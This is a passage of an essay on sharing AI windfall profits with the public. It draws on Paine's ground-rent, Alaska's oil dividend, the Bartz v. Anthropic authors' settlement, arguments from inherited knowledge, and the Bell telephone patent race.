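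### Why the claimants would be global

If people have a claim on natural resources because nobody made them, that claim should not depend on which country they live in. An American did no more than a farmer in Malawi to create the atmosphere. The Law of the Sea Convention follows this reasoning by requiring seabed mining to benefit people in both coastal countries and landlocked ones like Malawi. But in practice, the farmer's government would probably receive the money, and she would have to trust it to pass on her share.

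John Rawls objected to sharing natural resources globally because he thought a country's prosperity depends mainly on its institutions and culture. Japan became rich with few natural resources, while many countries with plenty are poor. Institutions and culture may explain why countries are rich or poor, but they do not give some people a better right to the atmosphere than others. The public subsidies that O'Keefe and colleagues mention are a stronger basis for national claims because taxpayers in particular countries paid for them, but they give those taxpayers no extra right to the natural inputs.

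The people with the widest claim to a share of AI's profits have the least power to press it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI's present course could exclude billions of people from its benefits, especially outside the rich countries. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that governments have stronger incentives to deal with inequality at home than between countries, and that "sharing" may make recipients dependent on the giver. Some motives for sharing abroad have little to do with justice. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that Trump administration officials have promoted foreign access to American AI to counter rivals' influence.

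The problem is worse because the $435 billion in the example comes to only $52 for each person alive, but almost $1,300 each if 340 million Americans keep it.

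## Alaska's oil dividend and equal payments to everyone

If everyone has an equal claim on natural resources, the simplest way to meet it is to pay everyone the same amount. This idea goes back at least to the 1790s. Alaska has made such payments every year since 1982 with income from its oil wealth, and some people now want to do the same worldwide with money from AI.

### Paine's ground-rent

Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. A farmer who clears and ploughs a field has a right to the value she adds, but she cannot separate that value from the soil, so landowners ended up with the soil as well. Paine thought they could keep their fields if they paid everyone else a "ground-rent" for the soil, which they had not made.

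Paine estimated that farming had made land ten times as valuable, and put the public's share at a tenth. The state would collect it when an owner died, and would take about twice as much from estates that went to distant relatives or strangers. In England this would raise about £5.7 million a year, enough to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. A young couple with £15 each could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres. Paine called the payment "not charity but a right", so rich people would get it too.

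Paine's plan goes further than his argument about land, because he applied the tenth to all property, including things people had made. He justified this on the separate ground that nobody gets rich without the help of society. The plan also falls short of the land argument in who gets paid. If the human race owned the earth, an English landowner should owe something to a peasant in France, but each of Paine's funds would have paid only the people of one country.

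### How Alaska calculates its payment

When oil production in northern Alaska took off in the 1970s, state legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income goes into the fund, which invests it, and nobody can spend the principal without another amendment. The fund held $83 billion in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

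Alaskans created the fund to save for the future and keep politicians from wasting the money, not to pay a debt. It still works somewhat like Paine's proposed fund, because oil companies pay the state for something they did not make and residents receive part of what the investments earn. New oil money now adds less than 1% a year to the fund, so the dividend could continue after the oil runs out.

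The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the legal formula. The state adds up the fund's net income over the last five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that among everyone eligible. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $25 billion, and 21% of it would be $5.25 billion. Half of that, shared among 625,000 people, would be $4,200 each.

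Adults and children qualify equally if they lived in Alaska for the whole qualifying year. Refugees and foreigners with permanent residence can claim, but people imprisoned for a felony during that year cannot. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in the state longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Paine's reasoning also leads to equal payments, since a man who moved to Alaska in 1950 did no more to create the oil than a child born there last year. But Alaska pays nothing to people outside the state.

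The table gives some of the yearly amounts, most of them from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| Year | Payment per person | |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 1984 | $331 | Lowest |
| 2000 | $1,964 | |
| 2015 | $2,072 | |
| 2016 | $1,022 | After the governor's cut |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Highest |
| 2024 | $1,702 | |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
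| 2026 | $1,200 | |

Some recent payments include extra money for energy bills, such as $298 in 2024 (Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*) and $200 in 2026 (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)). The 2025 payment was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Someone who collected all 45 payments would have received about $55,000, an average of about $1,220 a year.

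### Whether people work less

Economists usually expect people with unearned income to work a little less. Testing this in Alaska is hard because nearly everyone there gets the dividend, leaving no comparison group within the state. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) therefore built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the payments began. To study employment, they combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Between 1977 and 1981, the employment rate among people aged 16 and over was 63.9% in both the real and the synthetic Alaska.

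From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate was on average only 0.1 percentage points higher than the synthetic Alaska's. To test whether a gap of that size could be due to chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times, using other states and other starting years. About 94% of these comparisons produced a larger gap. However, the share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher than in the synthetic Alaska, a rise of 17% from its earlier level. Married women seem to account for much of the difference.

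Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaskans created jobs by spending their dividends locally, which made up for some people choosing to work less. Based on earlier research, they calculate that the extra income alone should have cut employment by 1.7 percentage points and that the extra spending should have added 1.0. Their estimates by industry fit this explanation. Employment seems to have fallen in industries that sell mainly outside the state, but hardly at all in those that depend on local customers.

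The study doesn't rule out an effect on employment. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so it could have missed the full 1.7-point effect. The dividend is also small. An average family gets about $3,900 a year, which few people could live on. The study is good evidence that a modest dividend doesn't cause a mass exit from work, but it can't show what would happen if AI profits funded a dividend large enough to replace wages.

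### What the payment does for poor households

An equal payment raises a poor family's income by a larger percentage than a rich family's. If each person gets $1,000, a family of four gets $4,000, which is 20% of an income of $20,000 but 2% of an income of $200,000. Wherever the poverty line is set, the payment will lift some families of four above it, but only those less than $4,000 below it.

Families' accounts suggest the money matters. Fortune describes a mother of two whose household's three payments would cover a $2,600 bill, while other Alaskans spend theirs on a winter holiday. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, and 20% said it had made none.

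Poor people can also lose other benefits if officials count extra cash as income. Alaska has long run a "hold-harmless" programme to protect people on public assistance from such losses. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* records that the dividend fund has paid for this programme since 1985. A world dividend would need similar protection in every country with means-tested benefits, or governments could take back much of what the poorest people received.

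### The cut of 2016

In May 2016 the Alaska legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for that year's dividends, following the formula. The state had a multibillion-dollar deficit, and in June Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this sum, reducing it to $695.65 million and each recipient's dividend by about $1,044. He told the Associated Press (2017) that it was "by far" his hardest decision as governor, but necessary if there were to be future dividends.

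Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue permanently for a particular purpose, because its drafters wanted each year's politicians to decide what the state needed most. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund. Wielechowski argued that the exception also covered the fund's earnings, which meant that the dividend formula worked automatically and the governor had nothing to veto.

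The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the exception covers money going into the fund but not money coming out. Voters in 1976 had seen nothing in the ballot question, the newspapers or the governor's column to suggest that they were giving up yearly control of the earnings. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". Alaskans have no enforceable right to the amount the formula produces, or to any payment unless the legislature approves one.

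The legislature has since used this freedom. For 2025, the governor proposed about $3,900 per person, KMXT reports, and the legislature settled on $1,000. The state now draws 5% of the fund's average value each year, which supplies more than 60% of the revenue it can spend as it chooses (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026)). Five percent of an $83 billion fund is about $4.2 billion, and a $1,000 dividend takes roughly 15% of that. Most of the rest can go to schools, roads and other services.

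Whether the cut was unjust depends on what Alaskans own. If they own the oil wealth together, they can decide together to spend more of it on schools, much as members of a housing cooperative can vote to spend a surplus on roof repairs instead of sharing it out. But if each resident owns a separate share, the veto was in effect a tax of $1,044 on every recipient, including babies and people with no other income, which few legislatures would openly pass.

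Other communities protect the individual payment better. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, contrasts Alaska with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, who share casino revenue among their members. Under tribal law, each member gets between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year, and a child's share goes into a trust until adulthood. A world fund could likewise write the size of the payment and the right to receive it into its founding rules. These protections matter more for a world fund than for Alaska's, because Alaskans can vote out legislators who cut their dividend.

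### How large a world fund would have to be

Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the nonprofit Windfall Trust, proposes a global fund that would hold wealth from AI and make regular payments to individuals, on the principle that everyone has a legitimate claim to part of that wealth. The nonprofit shares its name with one of the distributors O'Keefe and colleagues outlined in 2020.

Alaska's dividend is hard to scale up. Paying $1,000 to each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost $8.3 trillion a year, more than the annual profit of the $6.4 trillion company in the earlier examples. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need $166 trillion, or about 16 months of world output.

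A smaller fund would require a choice between paying people alive now and saving for people in the future. The company in the example would owe about $125 per person a year under the windfall clause. If the fund invested one year's money and paid out 5% annually, each person would get only about $6 a year, but the payments could continue indefinitely. Ignoring growth, the fund would need 20 years of such contributions to pay everyone $125 each a year from its investments alone. Alaska could afford to save because its residents did not depend on the dividend to live, whereas a farmer in Malawi might reasonably prefer the $125 now.

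The fund could instead give everyone shares that they could sell. Yelizarova warns against this by pointing to Russia, which gave citizens vouchers for state-owned companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many people needed cash and did not understand what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply, and a small group of rich men ended up with the companies. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which she attributes to a public education campaign and a steadier economy. Giving people a right to income that they cannot sell would avoid the problem, but they would have less control over what they own.

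### Finding and paying eight billion people

Even Alaska has trouble working out whom to pay. In 1982 it paid 470,897 dividends, although its official population was 464,300. The population figure may have been too low, or some people may have claimed more than they should. When the state set up a separate dividend division in 1988, 23 of its 57 positions were in enforcement. In 2024 the state paid 624,489 people, or 84% of its population. Many of the others had not lived there long enough, but some eligible people probably never applied.

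A world dividend would have to reach people without identity papers or bank accounts and prevent anyone from claiming twice. Governments could keep the lists of recipients, but some would leave out minorities they dislike or invent citizens to collect more money.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, tries to solve this without governments. A metal sphere called an Orb scans a person's irises to check that they are human and have not signed up before. When World launched, people who agreed to a scan received some of its cryptocurrency tokens, then worth a little over $2 each. The company hoped to play a part in a future basic income (Fortune, 2023). Blockworks' *World's killer consumer app might be UBI* reports that Altman still wants this, though it depends on the tokens' price.

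The project had verified 10 million people by January 2025, when it was already facing legal challenges in several countries (Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*). By July 2026 it had verified more than 18 million, or about 0.2% of the world's population, according to a company announcement carried by AAP (2026). At that pace, verifying everyone would take about 1,500 years. Its newest uses include checking Tinder profiles and keeping bots from buying concert tickets, but some analysts have called the project "problematic on many levels" because of its security and governance (Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026)).

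World also has no windfall to share. Its tokens are worth whatever buyers will pay, which was $0.36 each by July 2026. Blockworks reported that when World began scanning people in the United States, it gave people who had registered early 150 tokens, then worth about $150. Those tokens would have sold for $54 in July. World has made some progress on identifying recipients, but a claim on AI profits would also need a source of income.

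The Windfall Trust began with the fund itself. The Future of Life Institute planned a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on Earth, and was turning the project into a separate nonprofit in late 2024 (Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*). Its designers considered several legal forms, including a Guernsey trust, a Swiss association and a waqf, an Islamic perpetual trust (Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*).

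The organisation has since turned towards advising governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator", and its recent work includes an atlas of policy options and a scenario workshop. This may be sensible while there is no windfall to distribute, but the hardest part of the original plan, a fund that people everywhere could hold to its promises, has yet to be built.

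### Equal shares and unequal needs

The Windfall Trust also helped with *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about how to share wealth from AI. When money is limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need instead of spreading it thinly. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose the answer that AI is built on shared human knowledge, which seems to give everyone an equal claim. Some respondents may have given both answers without seeing a conflict. The survey reached only people with reliable internet access, and two-thirds of them were under 35, so it is weak evidence of what the world's poorest people want.

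Two-thirds of respondents wanted a global fund to send money directly to people, and only 9% preferred grants to governments or better public services. Yet when asked what their own community should get if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but do not trust governments to provide them. Almost half said they worried about corruption in any such fund.

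Equal payments ignore differences in need. A $125 payment does less for a woman who has to buy a wheelchair than for a neighbour who can walk, and a banker in Zurich would hardly notice it. Thomas Paine argued that the payment replaces an inheritance, which people do not lose by being healthy or rich. He also wanted to avoid "invidious distinctions" between those who qualified and those who did not. Under his plan, anyone who didn't want the money could leave it in the fund.

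Paine planned to help people in need with whatever was left after the equal payments. He expected £316,666 to remain each year, enough to give £10 to about 31,700 blind and lame people under 50. This assumed that a tenth of 21-year-olds would turn down their £15. If they all took the money they were due, the surplus would shrink to £166,666, enough to help only about 16,700 blind and lame people.

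A country can fix this by treating disability support as a separate duty and funding it through taxes. The dividend can then be equal because it doesn't have to meet every need. Paine's reply is weaker for a world dividend, because no world government collects taxes to support disabled people and many national governments provide very little. Some disabled people might receive no help other than the $125.

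Both the Future of Life Institute and Yelizarova would start with the poorest people and reach everyone else later. This is compatible with equal claims if those who wait eventually get the same amount. If the fund received enough each year for $125 per person, it could pay $1,250 to each person in the poorest tenth of the world in the first year, the same to the next tenth in the second year, and so on until it reached the richest in the tenth year. Everyone would get the same total, apart from interest, and the farmer in Malawi would have enough at once to buy livestock or repair a roof. But she would then get nothing for nine years while the money went to people better off than she is. Anyone who finds that absurd thinks need should decide who gets the money, and no longer holds that everyone owns an equal share.

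## Authors' settlements and the claim that AI rests on inherited knowledge

People wrote the text that AI models learn from, whereas nobody made the oil that funds Alaska's dividend. In late November 2026, some of these writers began receiving money from Anthropic under a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The settlement pays particular authors and publishers for particular works. A much broader claim is that AI companies owe something to everyone, because their models depend on knowledge that earlier generations left and nobody now owns.

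### The ruling on training and piracy

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books (*Bartz v. Anthropic*). The company had bought and scanned printed books, and Judge William Alsup found in his *Order on Fair Use* that it had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries.

American law permits some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use", particularly when the copy serves a new purpose and does not replace the original. In June 2025, Alsup applied this test separately to each of Anthropic's uses of the books. According to his summary, quoted in Sookman (2025), training Claude on them was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since the company only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent library.

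The authors did not allege that Claude's answers copied their books, according to the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. Alsup thought any competition they faced from AI writing was no different from competition from schoolchildren who had learned to write well. Vince Chhabria, another judge at the US District Court for the Northern District of California, disagreed within days in a similar case against Meta. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building an AI product that writes, and that harm to the market for a work matters more than the purpose of the copying. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm.

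Under Alsup's reasoning, a company owes an author nothing for training a model on a book it bought, but it can owe damages for a pirated copy that it never used in training. Anthropic says it trained none of its commercially released models on the two pirate collections in the settlement. The $1.5 billion is compensation for piracy and was not based on what the books contributed to Anthropic's revenue, although some news reports describe it as the price of Claude's training data.

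### Who gets the $1.5 billion

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated copies. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works, and the settlement comes to about $3,000 per work. American copyright law lets owners claim damages from a fixed range, here $200 to $150,000 per work, without proving what they lost. The most common award is $750. At the top rate, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, but the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing.

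To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identification number (ASIN). Its owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These rules, along with duplicate copies, help explain why the list contains far fewer than seven million books. Several Italian publishers asked the court to add books to the list. The court refused because people outside the settlement have no standing to object to it, though they can still sue Anthropic themselves. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from these outsiders.

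Some authors missed out because their publishers never registered their books. The Authors Guild (2026) has asked publishers to pay these authors themselves and to give up their own claims on books that have long been out of print. A court that needs a definite list may reasonably require registration, but an author's claim can then depend on the publisher's paperwork, even though an unregistered book is just as much the author's work.

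By mid-April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, and works with unresolved disputes would be paid later. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that the first instalment was $2,203.56 per work, for nearly 450,000 works. That is about 70% of the full award, and the rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Authors who published their own books keep the full amount. For other books, the default is an even split with the publisher, so an author would have received about $1,100 per work so far.

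The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million in fees. Martínez-Olguín decided that this would be a windfall given the hours they had worked, and allowed roughly $101.5 million (Law360, *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). Two other firms have appealed their exclusion from the fees (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*).

Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors consider the payment small compared with the continuing threat from AI. The settlement leaves them free to sue over anything Claude writes and anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. The $1.5 billion is about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, or a thousandth of its valuation in November.

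### A stolen recipe and an ancient one

Suppose Ana opens a bakery. She sells a plum cake made from a recipe she copied out of her neighbour's private notebook without asking. She also sells sourdough bread, made by a method people have used for thousands of years. She owes her neighbour for the recipe. It is much less obvious that she owes anyone for the sourdough, and if she does, paying her neighbour will not settle that debt.

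Under the Bartz settlement, Anthropic pays the owners of listed books a set sum, which a court enforces and the owners can spend as they like. The public's claim to a share of AI profits, based on inherited knowledge, has no list of works and no owner who could sue. It also does not depend on copyright. If a company trained its models only on books by authors who died centuries ago, no author could claim anything, but the company would rely even more heavily on inherited knowledge.

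Even a generous settlement with every author would also be small compared with the windfall. The company in the earlier examples makes $6.4 trillion a year in profit. If it paid $3,000 for each of seven million books, it would owe a one-time total of $21 billion, a little more than one day's profit. Anyone who thinks that training data entitles the public to a large share of AI profits therefore needs an argument that goes beyond copyright.

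### The argument from social inheritance

The best-known version of that argument is older than today's AI companies. In their 2008 book *Unjust Deserts*, the political economist Gar Alperovitz and his co-author Lew Daly argued for sharing the value of social inheritance, which is the knowledge, language and institutions that earlier generations left and that producers now use without paying. They summarise the book in *The Undeserving Rich*, published in Dollars & Sense.

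1. An American today produces about 15 times as much per hour as one in 1870, without working any harder.
2. Most of the increase comes from knowledge that built up over generations.
3. People alive today received that knowledge as a gift, so they have not earned the extra income it brings them.
4. The gift came to society as a whole and not to particular people, so it is a common inheritance.
5. Income from a common inheritance should benefit everyone.
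6. Those who collect far more of this income than others therefore owe part of it to the rest of society.

The idea that society should reclaim unearned income comes from 19th-century arguments about land. David Ricardo showed that landowners could grow rich merely because their land was fertile or well placed. John Stuart Mill thought that society should reclaim wealth "created by circumstances". According to a review in *Dollars & Sense*, Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly's *Unjust Deserts* adds to this tradition the claim that the more advanced a society becomes, the more its members depend on people who came before them.

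Alperovitz and Daly support the historical part with two estimates. The economist Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that technical change, broadly defined, accounted for nearly 90% of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949. William Baumol credited innovation since 1870 with nearly 90% of current output. Both figures suggest that knowledge matters a great deal, but neither measures inherited knowledge alone. Solow's figure is the growth left after he accounted for extra capital, so it includes anything else he did not measure. Both figures also include discoveries by people who were alive at the time and may have been paid well for them.

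The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon reached a similar figure by comparing countries. In *A Basic Income for All*, he argued that people in poor countries earn so little mainly because they lack social capital, not because they are lazy. He used the term to mean stored knowledge, including the skills of organising and governing, and access to privileged social connections. He judged from the gap between the richest and poorest countries that social capital produces at least 90% of income in places like the United States.

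Simon thought this could justify a flat income tax of 90%, to return the wealth to "its real owners", but he suggested that 70% would be enough. About half of the revenue would pay for all government programmes, and the rest would give every American about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30% of their income, which he considered generous because they had earned only about 10% of it.

The weakest step is from "nobody earned this income" to "everybody owns it". If a sunny summer doubles Ana's tomato crop, she did not earn the sunshine, but neither did her neighbours, and most people would let her keep the tomatoes. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, similarly argues that Alperovitz and Daly apply the idea of justice where it does not belong. They can answer that society made the knowledge, unlike the sunshine. But most of that knowledge came from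 people who have died and cannot be paid.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

An AI company's dependence on inherited knowledge is easier to see than a baker's. A baker uses what she has learned, while an AI company copies the written record of that knowledge and computes a product from it. Without the text, there would be no language model. Seger and colleagues make this connection between text and product when they describe generative AI as unlocking the economic value of training data.

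AI also depends on science that governments paid for. Alperovitz and Daly point out that the internet began as an American defence project, ARPANET, and that private companies showed little interest in computer networks until the end of the 1980s. Public money also supported early programming languages and computers. The farmer in Malawi did not help pay for this work, but she has as good a claim as any Californian to older inherited knowledge, such as Euclid's geometry.

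Simon's 90% figure is hard to use on her behalf because it better supports sharing income among Americans than sharing it with the world. Anyone with a copy of Euclid can use his theorems, in Malawi or in California, so much of the income gap between the two places must come from things Malawi lacks, such as well-funded schools, reliable institutions and business connections. Simon treated these as the joint property of each society's own members and left justice between nations aside.

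### Whether anything was taken

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of AI companies, has spoken of reclaiming "what was stolen from us" (quoted in Hale 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). "Stolen" is a fair description of pirated books, but an odd one for shared knowledge, because a company that trains a model on Shakespeare doesn't take Shakespeare away from anyone else. Seabed mining is different, since each nodule a miner removes leaves one fewer for others.

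The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that receiving a benefit does not by itself create a debt. In an example quoted in the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society*, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. After you have enjoyed listening from your window for 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thought you could refuse, because you never agreed to take part. He also argued that language and institutions do not create "a general floating debt which the current society can collect".

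Unlike the listener at the window, AI companies went looking for the text, downloaded it and built a business on it. That weakens the complaint that society is charging them for something they never asked for, but it doesn't show that they owe anything, since Ana also learned to make sourdough on purpose and owes nothing for it.

A better reply is that companies that keep their models private expect everyone else to respect their ownership, even though they relied on knowledge that nobody had restricted. If their products then take work from the people whose writing they were trained on, as Chhabria feared, those people are worse off than if the companies had not used their writing. A company that defends free use of other people's knowledge also has little ground to object if those people ask for freer access to its own. This reply supports compensation for displaced writers and perhaps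 more open models. It gives a much weaker claim to a reader who has lost nothing and can still borrow the same books.

### Whether cheap products already repay the public

AI companies may already be returning the value of inherited knowledge if they turn it into cheap medical advice or free translation. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 a month to Ana and costs her $20. She gains $30 a month without anyone having to set up a fund. Price cuts like those of 2026 would increase her gain.

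But a windfall is the money left with the company after customers have benefited from low prices. Ana's $30 gain doesn't justify the company keeping all its profit from the $20 she paid if part of that profit belongs to someone else. Her gain also doesn't help the farmer in Malawi if the farmer has no internet connection. Cheap products therefore compensate the public only in part, and the heaviest users benefit most.

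This objection is strongest while rivals keep cutting prices, because there may then be no windfall to claim, and much weaker if one company can charge far more than its costs.

### Whether every producer would owe

Nothing in the six steps is specific to AI. Ana's bakery depends on inherited knowledge of farming, ovens and hygiene, and she would produce very little without it. Under Simon's 70% tax, a baker with an income of $40,000 would pay $28,000 and receive $8,000 back. Many people who like the argument when it applies to billionaires would find it less appealing in her case.

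Simon, Alperovitz and Daly would accept the implication, since their argument is about income in general. An AI company would pay more than a baker only because it made more. At a rate of 70%, the company with $6.4 trillion in profits would owe almost $4.5 trillion a year, more than four times what it would owe under the windfall clause. A government could exempt modest incomes, but it would have to justify the exemption on other grounds, such as need, because the baker did not earn the knowledge she inherited either.

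AI companies might owe more than other companies if they relied more on inherited knowledge, but that is hard to show. Training on millions of books makes their reliance more visible, but a drug company would also have nothing to sell without centuries of chemistry and medicine. Social inheritance is therefore a poor reason for a special charge on AI companies, though it is a reason to tax their profits along with other large incomes.

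### Whether the dead can pass on a claim

Ana's neighbour can demand payment for the recipe because it is hers. But the people who developed sourdough are dead, and they did not leave their descendants a right to collect from bakers. Nozick's objection is especially strong here, because if people cannot charge for benefits they provide uninvited, they certainly cannot charge for benefits that somebody else provided. Copyright law also favours free use. When a copyright expires, anyone may copy the work, and the public does not collect royalties in the author's place.

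The best reply is that living people do not need to inherit the claim. Governments declared the seabed a common heritage although nobody had bequeathed it to humanity, and they could declare the same of old knowledge, since nobody alive has a better right to it than anyone else. But using knowledge does not deplete it, as mining depletes the mineral nodules on the seabed, so equal rights to knowledge could mean only that everyone may use it.

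Another reply is that people who benefit from earlier generations should do as much for later ones. The debt would then be owed to later generations, so the money would go to schools, libraries and research instead of equal payments to people alive now. A company could also meet the debt by publishing what it discovers. Simon noted that exporting knowledge costs little compared with sending tangible resources, which makes publishing an unusually cheap way to benefit people in poor countries as well as people not yet born.

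### Why being necessary does not settle the share

Even if the public has a claim, its size is hard to determine. Simon in effect asked how much income would disappear without social capital, and treated the answer as society's share. But other inputs pass the same test. If a model needs inherited text, engineers and computers to earn $100, removing any one of them would eliminate the whole $100, so the test would credit the full amount to each.

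| Input removed | What the model earns | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited text | $0 | $100 |
| Engineers | $0 | $100 |
| Computers | $0 | $100 |

If the public is entitled to $100 because losing the text would cost $100, then the engineers and the owners of the computers are each entitled to the same $100, because losing either of their contributions would also cost $100. The three losses add up to $300, but there is only $100 to share.

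Dividing the money equally would give each input about $33. But somebody could count the text as two inputs, literature and science, since the model needs both. The public would then get two of four shares, or $50. If the electricity company asked to be counted as well, the public would get two of five shares, or $40, even though the model would be the same in each case.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a more careful method in 1953. It averages what each input adds across every possible order in which the inputs could arrive. On Simon's figures, present effort alone would produce $10, and social capital raises that to $100. If social capital arrives second, it adds $90. If it arrives first, it adds nothing, because it produces nothing without present effort. The average is $45, half the $90 that Simon's method gives.

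Even this answer depends on how the inputs are counted. If engineers and computers count as separate inputs, and neither can produce anything without the other, social capital adds its $90 only when it comes last. That happens in a third of the possible orders, so its average contribution falls to $30. The same facts about production are compatible with a public share of 30%, 45% or 90%, and choosing between them requires a judgement about fairness.

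It might be better to ask how much profit is left after the company has paid what it takes to attract engineers, suppliers and investors. Economists call this surplus rent, and society could claim it without discouraging anyone from contributing. Cooperative Individualism's *Review of the Book*, which is sympathetic to Alperovitz and Daly, concedes that nobody has yet shown how much rent comes from inherited knowledge. Such knowledge may account for very little of a single AI company's rent, because its rivals can use the same books and published science for free. No company could earn a windfall without this knowledge, but when one company earns it and another doesn't, the difference must come from something the rivals lack, such as better ideas, more computers or a few months' head start.

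## The telephone patent race: luck, desert and winner-take-all gains

A company that wins an AI race by a few months may owe its lead partly to chance. Some philosophers think people have no right to keep everything that chance brings them, which could give others a claim on the winner's profits. The telephone is a useful test of this argument because two inventors took it to the US Patent Office on the same day, and less than four years later one company had almost the whole American telephone business.

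### How Bell's company took nearly everything

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on a way of sending sounds by wire. That same day, the engineer Elisha Gray filed a caveat, a provisional notice that he was still working on a similar device. Bell got his patent on 7 March, before he had transmitted an intelligible word. Beauchamp (2010) explains in *Who Invented the Telephone?* that Gray was concentrating on the telegraph and did not build his telephone straight away.

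Gray's designs still reached the market. Western Union, the country's dominant telegraph company, licensed them along with designs by Thomas Edison and others, and started a telephone business in 1878. It soon overtook Bell's licensees in cities such as New York and Chicago. The Bell company sued. Western Union, facing threats to its telegraph business, abruptly settled in November 1879, before any court had ruled. It left the telephone business and handed over its exchanges in 55 cities in return for a 20% cut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*.

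How much Bell gained then depended on how judges read his patent. Bell wanted his lawyer to stress the fluctuating electric current that carried the sound, and fell ill with worry when the lawyer relied instead on a broad claim to sending speech. The lawyer's approach succeeded in 1881, when a federal judge in Boston ruled that Bell had discovered "a new art" and could control every kind of telephone, including those with better transmitters invented by others. Courts abroad read the patent more narrowly, and a British journal called the broad claim "a preposterous proposition". Bell's company would have earned much less from the same invention under the foreign courts' reading.

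Bell's company brought about 600 lawsuits, and its patent reached the Supreme Court in 1887. The most dangerous challenger by then was Daniel Drawbaugh, not Gray. Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, said he had built telephones in the 1860s. In March 1888, the Court ruled four to three that he had not proved it. Only seven justices voted, because one had died and another had withdrawn over his family's Bell shares. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote for the dissenters in *Telephone Cases* that more than seventy witnesses supported Drawbaugh's account of an instrument he had in his shop by 1869. He called Bell "original, if not first", and the dissenters would have declared Bell's patent void. If one justice in the majority had changed sides, a company worth about $100 million would have lost its monopoly.

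Bell's opponents also accused him of adding Gray's ideas to his application with help from the Patent Office, a charge the Supreme Court rejected. Only the federal government could sue to cancel a patent for fraud. In 1885 a rival company, Pan-Electric, asked it to do so. The attorney general, Augustus Garland, owned Pan-Electric shares. He refused, but while he was on holiday his stand-in approved the suit. President Grover Cleveland halted it, although the government later brought its own case. Members of the public who thought the monopoly illegitimate had to rely on an official with a financial interest in the outcome.

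### Why rivals often arrive together

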